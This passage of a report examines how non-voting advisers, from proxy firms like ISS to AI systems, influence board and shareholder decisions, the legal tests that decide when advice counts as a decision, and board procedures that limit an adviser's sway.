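Shareholders' meetings provide the best measurements of shared advice outside the laboratory. Investment funds own shares in thousands of companies and can vote on matters such as director elections and executive pay. Many buy recommendations from a *proxy adviser*, a firm with no votes of its own. The largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), has more than 1,500 institutional clients, which vote at 50,000 meetings, according to *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (2026). ISS and its main rival, Glass Lewis, together control more than 90% of the industry, according to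 a US Justice Department decision described in Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026).

Shareholders tend to vote the way ISS recommends, but ISS and the shareholders could each object to a bad pay plan independently. In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Malenko and Shen (2018) explained how their 2016 article separated ISS's influence from this kind of agreement. They studied "say-on-pay" votes, which are non-binding shareholder votes to approve or reject executives' pay.

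In 2010 and 2011, ISS first checked whether a company's one-year and three-year shareholder returns were both below its industry's median. If so, it reviewed the company's pay in depth and was more likely to recommend a vote against it. A company just below this cut-off hardly differs from one just above it, except that ISS examines the lower company's pay more closely. If nothing else changes at the cut-off, a sudden drop in support for pay there must be due to the recommendations.

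On Malenko and Shen's graphs, negative recommendations were about 20 percentage points more common just below the cut-off, and shareholder support was about 5 points lower. The cut-off changed the recommendation for only about one company in five, so the effect on each of those companies was

5 / 0.20 = 25 percentage points

The full statistical analysis gave almost the same result. The drop in support disappeared in 2012, when ISS stopped using the rule, which suggests that shareholders had not been applying the same cut-off on their own.

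The estimate is much higher than the 6% to 10% that earlier researchers reached by other methods. It is imprecise because only 403 of the 2,020 votes were close enough to the cut-off for the main analysis. It also applies directly only to companies near the cut-off. As Aghion and Tirole's model would predict, the influence was stronger at companies with more small or short-term institutional investors, who have less reason to do their own research.

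Moving a quarter of the votes rarely changed the outcome. All 1,764 pay plans ISS supported passed, as did all but 29 of the 256 it opposed. Average support was 93.2% when ISS supported a plan, so even a loss of 25 points would usually leave a comfortable majority. But companies respond when a large minority votes against them. Malenko and Shen cite research in which about 80% of British companies with more than 20% dissent removed controversial pay practices. An AI adviser that persuades two of seven directors could similarly lose the vote but still lead managers to revise their proposal.

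ISS has replied that its recommendations match the votes because many investors share its principles. This cannot easily explain a sudden drop at an arbitrary cut-off, but the drop is consistent with a related defence, that investors choose to rely on ISS. *Proxy Advisory Firms* quotes a passage in which the US Government Accountability Office describes institutional investors as sophisticated and free to choose how they use these firms. An investor could hire ISS because it shares the investor's views and then follow its advice without reading it. ISS would still have influence, since a different recommendation would produce a different vote, but the investor would have chosen to give it.

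Malenko and Shen's design also cannot separate deference from persuasion. Below the cut-off, ISS studied a company's pay more closely and may have found real problems, which shareholders then read about in its report. Some of the 25 points could come from investors who checked the evidence and agreed.

### New rules and AI replacements

American officials have begun to treat this influence as a problem. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, a speech given in January 2026, the head of the SEC's investment management division said that proxy advisers' recommendations can become "industry-wide fiats" and admitted that the SEC had contributed to this (Daly, 2026). Its past guidance may have led fund managers to see proxy advice as protection from regulators. Nearly all of them had also adopted policies of voting on everything, so the rules had increased their workload as well as given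 them a safe way to delegate it.

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the SEC and other agencies to examine proxy advisers, and five states have sued ISS since late 2025. In August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter saying it did not intend to challenge ISS's business. The letter had assumed that ISS would advise only on voting and governance, but ISS now also sells consulting to companies. The withdrawal is not a finding that ISS broke the law, and federal courts have blocked some state restrictions on proxy advisers. A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 would restrict "robovoting", in which investors' votes automatically follow an adviser's recommendations (Congress.wiki, 2026).

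Some investors have replaced proxy advisers with AI. In January 2026, JPMorgan Asset Management, which manages more than $7 trillion, dropped both ISS and Glass Lewis for an internal system called Proxy IQ (Fortune, 2026). The system analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, 2026). Wells Fargo has also adopted an AI voting tool. Daly, an SEC official, called AI "a compelling opportunity" for voting but said it should not replace human judgement (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes*, 2026).

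If many investors build their own systems, their errors may become more independent than when most of them bought advice from the same two firms. But within JPMorgan, all the portfolio managers now receive recommendations from one system, which could reduce differences between them. If several investors build their tools on the same language model, they could replace a shared proxy adviser with another shared source of errors. Proxy advisers are also turning to AI. Dina (2026) reports in *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre* that Glass Lewis, which serves more than 1,300 investors, merged in September 2026 with Clarity AI, which sells AI analysis and sustainability data.

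Early evidence conflicts on whether ISS lost influence in 2026. *Staying Alive*, by Carter, Carlock and colleagues, found that in S&P 500 companies' pay votes up to the end of June, plans that ISS opposed received 28 percentage points less support than those it backed, up from 26 points in 2025. *The 2026 Proxy Season in Progress* (Jones, Vanbastelaer and Grantz, 2026) found that the gap at S&P 500 companies had fallen from 29.9 points in 2021 to 22.6 by mid-June 2026. The different periods may explain part of the conflict, but not why the two figures for 2026 are so far apart.

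Neither gap measures influence. Carter and colleagues note that ISS opposed fewer pay plans in 2026. If it stopped opposing the mildest cases, the plans it still opposed would be worse on average and would lose more support even if every investor ignored ISS. Jones and colleagues report better evidence from votes on plans to pay staff in shares. ISS recommended against a growing share of these plans, yet the results hardly changed. This suggests that investors did not follow the additional negative recommendations, although the results may not be a sensitive test because shareholders reject only a few such plans in a typical year.

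### Whether discussion corrects a shared error

Directors can talk before they vote, which the participants in Kawamura and Vlaseros's experiment could not. In the seven-director model, suppose each director defers half the time and the adviser is wrong. The chance that at least one director still has the right answer is

1 − 0.65⁷ = 0.951

If that person could always convince the others, discussion would raise the board's accuracy in these cases from 20% to 95%. If the directors instead followed the initial majority, accuracy would stay at 20%. The benefit of discussion therefore depends on whether one person with the right answer can persuade a majority with the wrong one.

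*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports an experiment in which discussion mostly made people more confident. Human judges first saw AI systems debate a question. When they then discussed it among themselves, their accuracy went from 63% to 62%, while their confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In groups that mixed people with AI judges, the people's accuracy rose from 54% to 57% and their confidence from 71% to 76%. Neither change in accuracy was significant, but such small changes do not rule out a modest benefit. The experiment did not involve boards.

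The debate beforehand seemed to help more than the discussion, particularly for judges who started with lower accuracy. Judges who heard from a single AI consultant became 2 to 3 points less accurate. None of these changes remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, but they fit the view that people notice errors more easily when they hear an opposing case than when they talk to colleagues who heard the same case.

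A show of hands early in a meeting could spread an error further. MS2Discovery's *The Dark Side of the Vote* (2026) describes an experiment in which some voters were biased. Learning which choice was popular improved decisions when a minority was biased and worsened them when a majority was. On a board of seven, hearing the other directors' views may correct two who were misled by an AI summary, but it puts pressure on the two who were right if the summary misled the other five.

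Groups also spend too much time on information that everyone already has, a pattern that *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) cites from older research by Stasser and Titus. When all directors read the same AI summary, its contents become shared information of this kind. A director who knows something the summary omits, such as a customer's private complaint, has to bring it up while the others discuss what they all know.

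The same research found that groups of AI agents reached more agreement than the human groups they were supposed to imitate. Some executives rehearse board meetings with digital replicas of the directors, and quick agreement among the replicas may hide an objection that the real directors would have kept raising.

Discussion can improve accuracy when members start from separate judgements. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) had groups of three AI agents estimate quantities in pictures and rate papers, with each agent answering alone before the group deliberated. On the papers, the group's final answer was slightly closer to the verdict of human experts than the average of its three opening answers was. The groups included no people, but the result shows that deliberation can do more than average out errors. Directors who all begin with the same AI recommendation have fewer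 separate judgements to work with.

### One model advising many boards

A shared error can also spread across companies. Suppose 100 boards like the one in the model face the same question, such as whether interest rates will fall next year. If they decide independently and without AI, about 13 will be wrong on average, and it is extremely unlikely that more than half will be.

Now suppose that all their directors defer half the time to the same adviser, which is right 80% of the time. When it is right, only about one board in 100 gets the answer wrong. When it is wrong, 80 do. The average number of mistaken boards is

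0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 80 = 17

A better adviser lowers the average number of boards that are wrong, but many boards can still be wrong on the same question. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, about nine boards are wrong on average, which is fewer than without AI. But on one question in ten, 80 boards still make the same mistake. Each company could sensibly adopt this adviser to improve its own decisions. But a pension fund that owned shares in all 100 companies could absorb 13 scattered mistakes much more easily than 80 simultaneous ones.

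The UAE's National Artificial Intelligence System creates this risk inside one government. A ministry that reviews a state company's plan may have consulted the same adviser as the company. If the system underestimated a cost, the review could repeat the error and appear to confirm the estimate.

Nobody has measured such shared errors among real boards that use AI. Proxy advisers are a partial precedent. Dey, Starkweather and White cite studies that link them to more standardised pay plans and lower company value, and others that find benefits from their monitoring. Levina's simulations, in which leading models kept recommending the same fashionable strategies, suggest that AI advice could also make companies' strategies more alike. The risk is smaller for questions that concern only one company, such as whether to promote a particular manager, unless the model misjudges managers in the same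 way everywhere.

Several AI products may not provide independent advice if they run on the same model. Asking one model the same question several times may average out random variation in its answers, but it won't correct an error the model learned in training. Birchall reports that customers of Diligent, a board software company, want AI specialists such as a Middle East expert, a sustainability expert and a futurist. If one model fills all three roles, their agreement on a proposal is much weaker evidence than agreement between three people who learned their subjects separately.

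## When the law treats advice as a decision

Courts and regulators usually look for facts that are easier to establish than how much influence an adviser has, such as a right to vote, a board's habit of obeying the adviser, or access to confidential papers. The same adviser can therefore count as an outsider under one law and a director under another.

| Law | What the result depends on | Does having no vote settle it? |
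| --- | --- | --- |
| US liability for misleading share offerings | The formal powers that the offering document gives a person | Largely |
| UK law on shadow directors | Whether directors usually follow a person's instructions | No |
| US ban on shared directors, as regulators read it | Whether a competitor has used an observer to get into the boardroom | No |
| US review of foreign investment | Whether an investor can observe the board of a sensitive business | No |
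| EU data protection law | Whether a decision draws strongly on an automated score | No |
| EU AI Act | Whether a system materially influences decisions | No, but the supplier makes the first assessment |
| New York City's hiring-tool law | How much weight an employer gives a tool's output | No, but the employer makes the first assessment |

### Formal power

A company that sells shares to the American public must file a registration statement describing its business. If the statement is misleading, investors can sue the company's directors, and anyone the statement names as "performing similar functions", without having to prove intent to deceive. Hardiman (2019), in *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, decided for a US appeals court whether that phrase covers non-voting observers.

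Tibet Pharmaceuticals controlled a Chinese maker of traditional medicines. It offered three million shares at $5.50 each without disclosing that the business had defaulted on a government loan. A bank then auctioned the business's assets, and the share price collapsed. Investors sued two board observers, among others. The investment bank that arranged the offering had chosen both observers, and Tibet had warned in its registration statement that they might "significantly influence the outcome of matters" before the board.

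The trial judge thought the observers arguably had more influence than any single director, who had only one vote, and left the question to a jury. Hardiman and one of the two other appeal judges disagreed. The observers could not vote, they represented the investment bank, and shareholders could not remove them. The majority considered their possible influence on the board "not a grant of power at all". Hardiman wrote that an outside analyst with a good reputation might also influence a board, but nobody would call the analyst a director.

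Judge Cowen dissented, arguing that "influence is itself a form of power". Directors can be outvoted, and an observer may get the result they want without voting. The company had also agreed to pay the observers as much as its independent directors. Hardiman in effect counted only votes, as the Banzhaf index does, while Cowen counted influence, as the Hoede-Bakker index does.

The ruling does not protect observers from all liability. Investors can still use other laws against fraud, and the ruling depends on how the registration statement described the two men, not on what they did. If the statement had described them as having directors' powers, the title "observer" would not have protected them.

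But Hardiman's approach still allows an adviser a lot of influence. He cited an earlier case in which investors said that a company's officers and directors had "relied completely" on a lawyer. The earlier court said that heavy reliance did not show that the lawyer was "calling the shots". By the same reasoning, a board could follow an AI adviser on every item without making the adviser's supplier a director.

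The observers in *Obasi* represented a private firm, but in *Desktop Metal, Inc. v. Nano Dimension Ltd* (McCormick, 2025), the US government wanted an observer as a safeguard. Nano, an Israeli company, had agreed to buy Desktop Metal, an American firm whose 3D printers make parts for missile defence. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews such purchases for security risks, wanted a non-voting observer at all of Nano's board meetings. The observer would report breaches of the security agreement and put US national security above any other interest. Freshfields' *Delaware Chancery Court Orders Buyer to Execute CFIUS Mitigation Agreement* adds that the observer had to be a US citizen approved by the government.

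Nano could refuse to complete the purchase if the government's conditions limited its control over more than 10% of Desktop's business, measured by revenue. It objected to the observer but did not argue that the observer crossed this threshold, so McCormick did not have to decide whether an observer's role can amount to control. She did read the contract narrowly, counting only a transfer of managerial authority. On that reading, none of the conditions Nano disputed gave anyone else control of Desktop.

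Murchinson, a hedge fund that owned part of Nano, opposed the purchase. An Israeli court had let two of the fund's candidates, who later became directors, observe board meetings while it considered whether shareholders had validly elected them. In July 2024 one of these observers argued that Nano should wait for Desktop to go bankrupt and then buy its assets. The chief executive rejected the idea, and the directors approved the purchase unanimously.

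In November the Israeli court recognised both observers as directors. Murchinson won two more seats in December, which gave it four of the ten. The other six directors soon resigned after Murchinson threatened them with personal legal claims, and the new board did not give CFIUS a substantive reply for 38 days. Murchinson's election victory and legal threats probably mattered more to this reversal than its board votes, because four directors cannot outvote six. McCormick ordered Nano to complete the purchase, which it did on 2 April 2025, according to Desktop's lawyers, Quinn Emanuel.

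### Habit

Nano also argued that the government's observer would probably be a *shadow director* under Israeli law. A shadow director would owe Nano a duty of loyalty, and that duty would conflict with putting US security first. McCormick found that Nano had not proved this. An Israeli court had rejected a similar argument about Murchinson's observers, because people who are not directors "frequently take an active part" in board meetings.

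In the UK, the Companies Act 2006 defines a shadow director as a person on whose directions or instructions the directors are "accustomed to act". A shadow director owes the company a director's duties as far as these can apply. If the company fails, a court may order a shadow director to contribute to its debts or ban that person from running companies, even if they were called an adviser.

In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (2000), the government wanted to ban two advisers to a failed company from acting as directors. The Court of Appeal interpreted the definition broadly and held that advice can count as a direction, even if the directors kept some of their own judgement and the adviser influenced only part of the business. But other English judgments require that a majority of the board regularly follow the adviser.

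The Act makes an exception for professional advice. A person does not become a shadow director merely because the directors act on advice that person gives in a professional capacity. Without this exception, a company's lawyer could become a shadow director by giving good advice that the board always followed.

An AI system cannot be a shadow director, because it is not a legal person. Its supplier or an executive might be one if the directors were in fact following that party's wishes. For example, if an executive instructed the system to recommend the executive's favourite projects, directors who routinely accepted its recommendations would be acting on the executive's guidance, whether or not they knew it. The argument is harder to make against a supplier that never sees the board's questions. It is also unclear whether a program's automatic output counts as advice its supplier gives in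 a professional capacity.

This test resembles a measure of how often directors follow the adviser, but its threshold is much higher than the 14% at which the adviser in the seven-director model had as much influence as a voting member. A court would be very unlikely to describe directors who follow an adviser on one decision in seven as accustomed to act on its instructions. An adviser can therefore have as much influence as a voting member without coming close to qualifying as a shadow director.

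Influence is also hard to prove. Minutes record only what directors agreed to, so a court needs other evidence, such as emails in which directors abandon a plan after hearing the adviser's view.

### Access

Competition law focuses more on what an observer learns. Section 8 of the US Clayton Act bars anyone from being a director or officer of two competing companies, with exceptions for small companies and small overlaps. The ban removes an opportunity for competitors to coordinate or share secrets, so a regulator does not have to prove that they did either.

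The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission argued in their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) that an observer can count as a director under this ban "in certain circumstances". They filed the statement in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which partly concerned Microsoft's observer. They reasoned that if the law prevents a company from sending a director to a competitor's meetings, the company cannot get into the same meetings by calling its representative an observer.

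The agencies also cited an earlier energy case, in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) worried that observers would let competing firms see each other's confidential information and influence each other's decisions. In December 2024, under Justice Department scrutiny over similar concerns, the Chinese technology company Tencent gave up its right to appoint directors and observers at the games company Epic.

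The statement is the agencies' opinion, and the court did not rule on it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Microsoft's observer had left four months before Musk and the other plaintiffs added the claim. The judge dismissed the claim because they could not show a current or imminent injury.

Both parties' appointees at the FTC supported the filing, although Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, would have left out a separate argument about unfair competition. Ferguson became the FTC's chair later that month. Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny's Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* (2025) interpreted the agencies' statement as a sign of closer scrutiny for companies of all sizes.

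Since 2020, American rules have let CFIUS review some foreign investments that are too small to give control, if the business handles critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A right to observe the board can bring such an investment under review, just as a right to a board seat can. If observers learn a great deal, it makes sense that CFIUS treats a foreign investor's observer as a possible threat but wanted an observer of its own on Nano's board as a safeguard.

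Access also matters under the insider-trading rules. Hardiman explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission looks past titles such as "advisory" or "emeritus" director and asks whether the person's duties are likely to give them inside information. He did not apply this test to registration statements, because the insider-trading rules have a different purpose. An adviser could therefore count as a director when selling shares in the company but not when investors sue over its registration statement.

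None of these rules was written for software, but the concerns behind them apply to an AI supplier. If two competing airlines give their board papers to the same supplier's system, information can pass between them even if the system has no vote. Keeping the two companies' data separate prevents this. To apply the ban on shared directors, a regulator would still have to show that the supplier was in effect serving on both boards.

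### How heavily a decision relies on AI

Rules for automated decisions come closer to measuring influence. With some exceptions, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company might try to avoid this rule by having a program recommend and a person decide.

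SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, arguing that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice limited that strategy in December 2023.

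The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. SCHUFA, the credit agency, argued that only the lender made a decision. That interpretation would have left a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the lender did not know how the score worked and the agency could say that it had decided nothing.

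This reasoning applied even if a high score did not guarantee a loan. In this respect, SCHUFA's scores resembled VITAL's power to block investments. But the regulation protects only human beings, so a start-up that VITAL rejected could not have relied on it. An employee whom a board dismissed on an AI system's recommendation might be able to rely on it.

It would be harder to show that a board draws strongly on a recommendation than that a bank draws strongly on a score. How often banks refuse applicants with low scores is a kind of agreement rate, and a bank often knows little else about an applicant. Directors have other sources of information and might have reached the same conclusion without the recommendation. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the test is instead whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". A decision should fail that test if a director only clicks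 "approve", but it might pass if the director carefully reads an AI summary, even a slanted one.

**The EU AI Act.** This law imposes its main duties on "high-risk" uses, including credit scoring and decisions to hire, promote or dismiss people. Advice on most acquisitions is outside the list. Even a system on the list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Act names four situations in which this exemption can apply:

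- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result.
- It performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

A system that builds profiles of individual people is always high-risk if its use is on the list.

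The fourth situation is the most doubtful for an adviser. The Act's introductory text lists examples such as indexing, searching and translating documents, which are expected to have very little effect on the later assessment. A supplier might argue that summarising candidates' applications is a similar task. But AI summaries shifted readers' ratings in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, so preparing information can materially influence a decision even if the system recommends nothing.

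The supplier makes the first assessment of whether its system is exempt and must document its reasons. It judges the system by its intended purpose, but customers may come to rely on it more heavily than the supplier intended. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for listed uses, such as hiring, until as late as December 2027.

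Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer must get an independent bias audit of the tool, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Under the city's rules, the law applies when the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors.

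Weight is a poor guide to influence. Suppose an employer gives 35% of the weight to an interview, 35% to work experience and 30% to an AI score, and two candidates receive these marks out of 100:

| | Interview | Experience | AI score | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First candidate | 70 | 80 | 90 | 79.5 |
| Second candidate | 72 | 80 | 60 | 71.2 |

Adding the AI score changes the winner from the second candidate to the first. Although the AI score has the smallest weight, it changes the result because the candidates differ most on it. The employer could still argue that the tool falls outside the law.

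Employers' own interpretations have made the law hard to enforce. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their tools did not substantially assist decisions. Outsiders could not tell these employers from those that ignored the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same 32.

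### Who answers for bad advice

Company laws generally require human directors because directors' duties can be enforced only if someone can be held responsible for a breach. A court can order a director to pay compensation or ban them from running companies, and some breaches are crimes. Software has no money or career to lose. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows only natural persons to be directors. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies has the same rule, and the country's financial regulator considers SKAI's appointment unlawful.

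If SKAI's vote is invalid, few of the board's decisions are likely to change. With all eight members voting and no casting vote, SKAI's vote can change the result only when the seven people favour a proposal by four to three and SKAI votes no. The proposal then appears to fail on a four-four tie, although the valid votes favour it.

Taking away an AI system's vote avoids this legal problem, but the people and companies that use the system remain responsible for its analysis. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own statements. It ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about discounted bereavement fares.

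A company might try to recover its losses from the system's supplier, but software contracts often cap what the supplier has to pay. New EU rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, make suppliers liable for defective software as they are for other products. People can claim compensation under these rules for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but a company that overpaid for an acquisition on an AI system's advice can't use them to recover its loss.

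Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, or from outside experts whom the company selected with reasonable care. The law refers to the expert as a "person", so a program's output probably does not qualify by itself, but a report that the finance chief wrote with the program's help might. Directors therefore have a reason to prefer AI analysis with an executive's name on it, even if the executive hardly checked it.

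This protection can reward directors for following advice that they doubt. Suppose a director thinks there is a 60% chance that a recommendation is wrong. If following it turns out to be a mistake, the director bears a personal cost of 1 in blame and legal risk. If overruling it is a mistake, the cost is 3, because the director ignored an expert. The expected costs are

- following the advice: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6
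- overruling it: 0.4 × 3 = 1.2

The director is safer following the advice, even while believing it is probably wrong. Overruling it is safer only when the director is more than 75% sure it is wrong. A director who follows advice they believe is wrong may not be relying on it in good faith, and so may lose the protection, but it is hard to prove what someone privately believed.

Courts have refused to protect directors who hardly examined what they approved. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court reviewed a board's decision to sell its company after a two-hour meeting. The directors had relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and had not seen the merger agreement. The court held that the talk was not the kind of report they could safely rely on, and that they had been grossly negligent.

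An Australian case is closer to how directors might use AI summaries. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the directors of the Centro property group had approved accounts that wrongly described about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on managers and outside accountants, and argued that they had received too many papers to notice every error. The court held that directors must read and understand the accounts themselves, and that a board can control how much information it receives. Directors who had read only an AI summary would have had no better defence.

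## Procedures that limit an adviser's influence

A board can limit an AI adviser's influence without waiting for a court to decide whether advice has become a decision. It can change when directors see the adviser's work, who else supplies options, and what directors have to write down. These procedures reduce the influence of good advice as well as bad, so their value depends partly on how good the adviser is.

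### Recording a first view

Each director can send the company secretary a provisional vote before the secretary releases the AI system's recommendation. This limits deference, because directors can then compare the advice with a view they have already formed. If the secretary also holds back the system's summary, the procedure limits framing too.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for signs of disease in X-rays. Eleven saw an AI system's flags from the start, and eight made their own diagnosis before seeing them. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71% of the findings the system flagged, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first.

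The radiologists who diagnosed first then changed their minds in only about 5% of the cases where the system disagreed with them. The system was right 94% of the time and they were right 90% of the time, so keeping to their own diagnoses was less useful than it would be with a poor adviser. On the findings with the most reliable answers, diagnosing first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the system was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the system was right. With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance.

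In the seven-director model, the effect of recording first views depends on how accurate the adviser is. Suppose recording them cuts each director's following rate from 50% to 11%. The board's accuracy then rises from 83.0% to 88.1% if the adviser is right 80% of the time, but falls from 94.8% to 90.5% if the adviser is right 95% of the time.

Time also matters. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of documents, some less trustworthy than others, and asked them to write a reasoned decision on a civic question. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes. Their average scores, based mainly on the number of valid arguments, were:

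| When participants could use a language model | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Starting alone hurt people who were short of time and seemed to help those who had plenty. The differences within the 30-minute column could be due to chance, but the reversal between the two columns is much harder to explain by chance. With 30 minutes, people who used the model only at the end also wrote essays that were less one-sided than those of people who never had it. A director who opens 300 pages of board papers the night before a meeting is closer to the 10-minute group. A board that wants useful first views therefore needs to send its papers earlier or make them shorter.

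Advice can still move people who have already formed a view. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved about halfway from their own baseline assessment to the AI system's (a weight of advice of 0.51), and time pressure strengthened the effect. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people screening CVs made their own decision on each candidate before seeing an AI recommendation. They had a piece of information that the system lacked. Showing them the system's reasoning made them trust it more but use that information less.

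### Separate sources for options, summaries and recommendations

A board can limit agenda-setting by refusing to decide until it has at least two options from different sources. In the earlier budget example, a proposer got 80 million approved because nobody had proposed 50 million, which would have won. The sources should differ because a proposer who supplies both options can pair a favourite with a hopeless alternative.

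The evidence from boards is anecdotal. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* draws on conversations with more than 50 board chairs, vice chairs and committee heads in 2024. An Austrian chair asked a language model to simulate scenarios for a proposed acquisition, and the board concluded that the deal exceeded its appetite for risk. The company's managers now routinely include scenario analysis in their proposals. The board might have rejected the deal anyway, and preparing alternatives for every item would take a lot of staff time.

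A board can also use one system to summarise its papers and another to recommend a decision, or do without the recommendation. This limits framing, because the system that recommends an acquisition no longer determines which facts about it the directors read first.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared AI help that gives a recommendation with AI help that gives people hypotheses to assess. Their 290 participants performed equally well with either, but those who received recommendations needed less evidence to decide and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices. The mix of errors matters to a board if approving a bad acquisition costs more than missing a good one, but a board that checked only its overall accuracy would not notice the change.

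Separation does not help if both systems use the same incomplete data. INSEAD Knowledge describes a board that approved a safety plan based on employee surveys that left out contractors. Incidents fell among the company's own staff and rose at contractors' sites.

### A second adviser

A second opinion makes people rely less on the first adviser, but it doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. In the first experiment of *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), 428 people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI system that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. Some of them also saw another person's judgement. Those who did followed the system less often both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Their reliance on the system fell even when the other person usually agreed with it.

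*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports a small benefit from adding AI advisers in experiments with 348 participants. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. Having three advisers instead of one raised people's accuracy from about 71% to 74% when they predicted incomes, and from about 64% to 68% when they predicted whether speed daters wanted to meet again. It made no significant difference when they predicted reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

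Agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect. When participants had correctly answered a question about a person's income but at least two of three AI advisers disagreed, they kept their answer 60% of the time if the third adviser supported it and 21% of the time if all three were against it. Tsuchiya and Baba did not randomly assign which cases had an adviser who dissented from the other two, so the cases may have differed in other ways, but the gap was similar on the other two tasks. If a board buys three products built on one model, the products will tend to agree, which may make a shared mistake harder to resist.

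### An AI devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against whatever the group seems to favour. This limits deference because the group hears an objection even when no director wants to raise one.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested this in combination with other procedures. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member knew some facts that the others did not, and the group could identify the best candidate only by sharing them. In two thirds of the groups, an AI facilitator summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and suggested an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It did not know which candidate was best.

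Without the facilitator, all three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups (33%). With it, they did so in 26 of 46 groups (57%), whether the facilitator wrote to members privately or to the whole group. The experiment cannot show how much of this gain came from the devil's advocate. Some of the gain may also reflect greater agreement, since a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and groups with the facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous. But discussions improved in at least one way, because groups with a shared facilitator revealed more private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7.

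Software may find it easier than a junior colleague to raise a counterargument. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 groups, each with one junior and three senior members. AI counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and participants more satisfied. In another version, the junior member could send objections privately to the AI system, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Junior members then contributed more but felt less safe and less satisfied. A company secretary who plans to use an AI system to pass on directors' objections anonymously should therefore ask those directors whether they want this.

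These results concern how people felt, and a better atmosphere does not guarantee a better decision. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant was relieved that "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought the group might as well save its energy and decide without AI if the outcome was the same either way.

### Asking for reasons

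If directors have to explain a decision only when it departs from the advice, following the advice becomes the easier choice. A board can remove this imbalance by asking for a reason in both cases, preferably one that cites evidence from outside the adviser's report. The rule is meant to reduce deference, including deference caused by fear of blame.

Prompts that force people to reflect have a mixed record. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts for five tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. A control group received no prompt.

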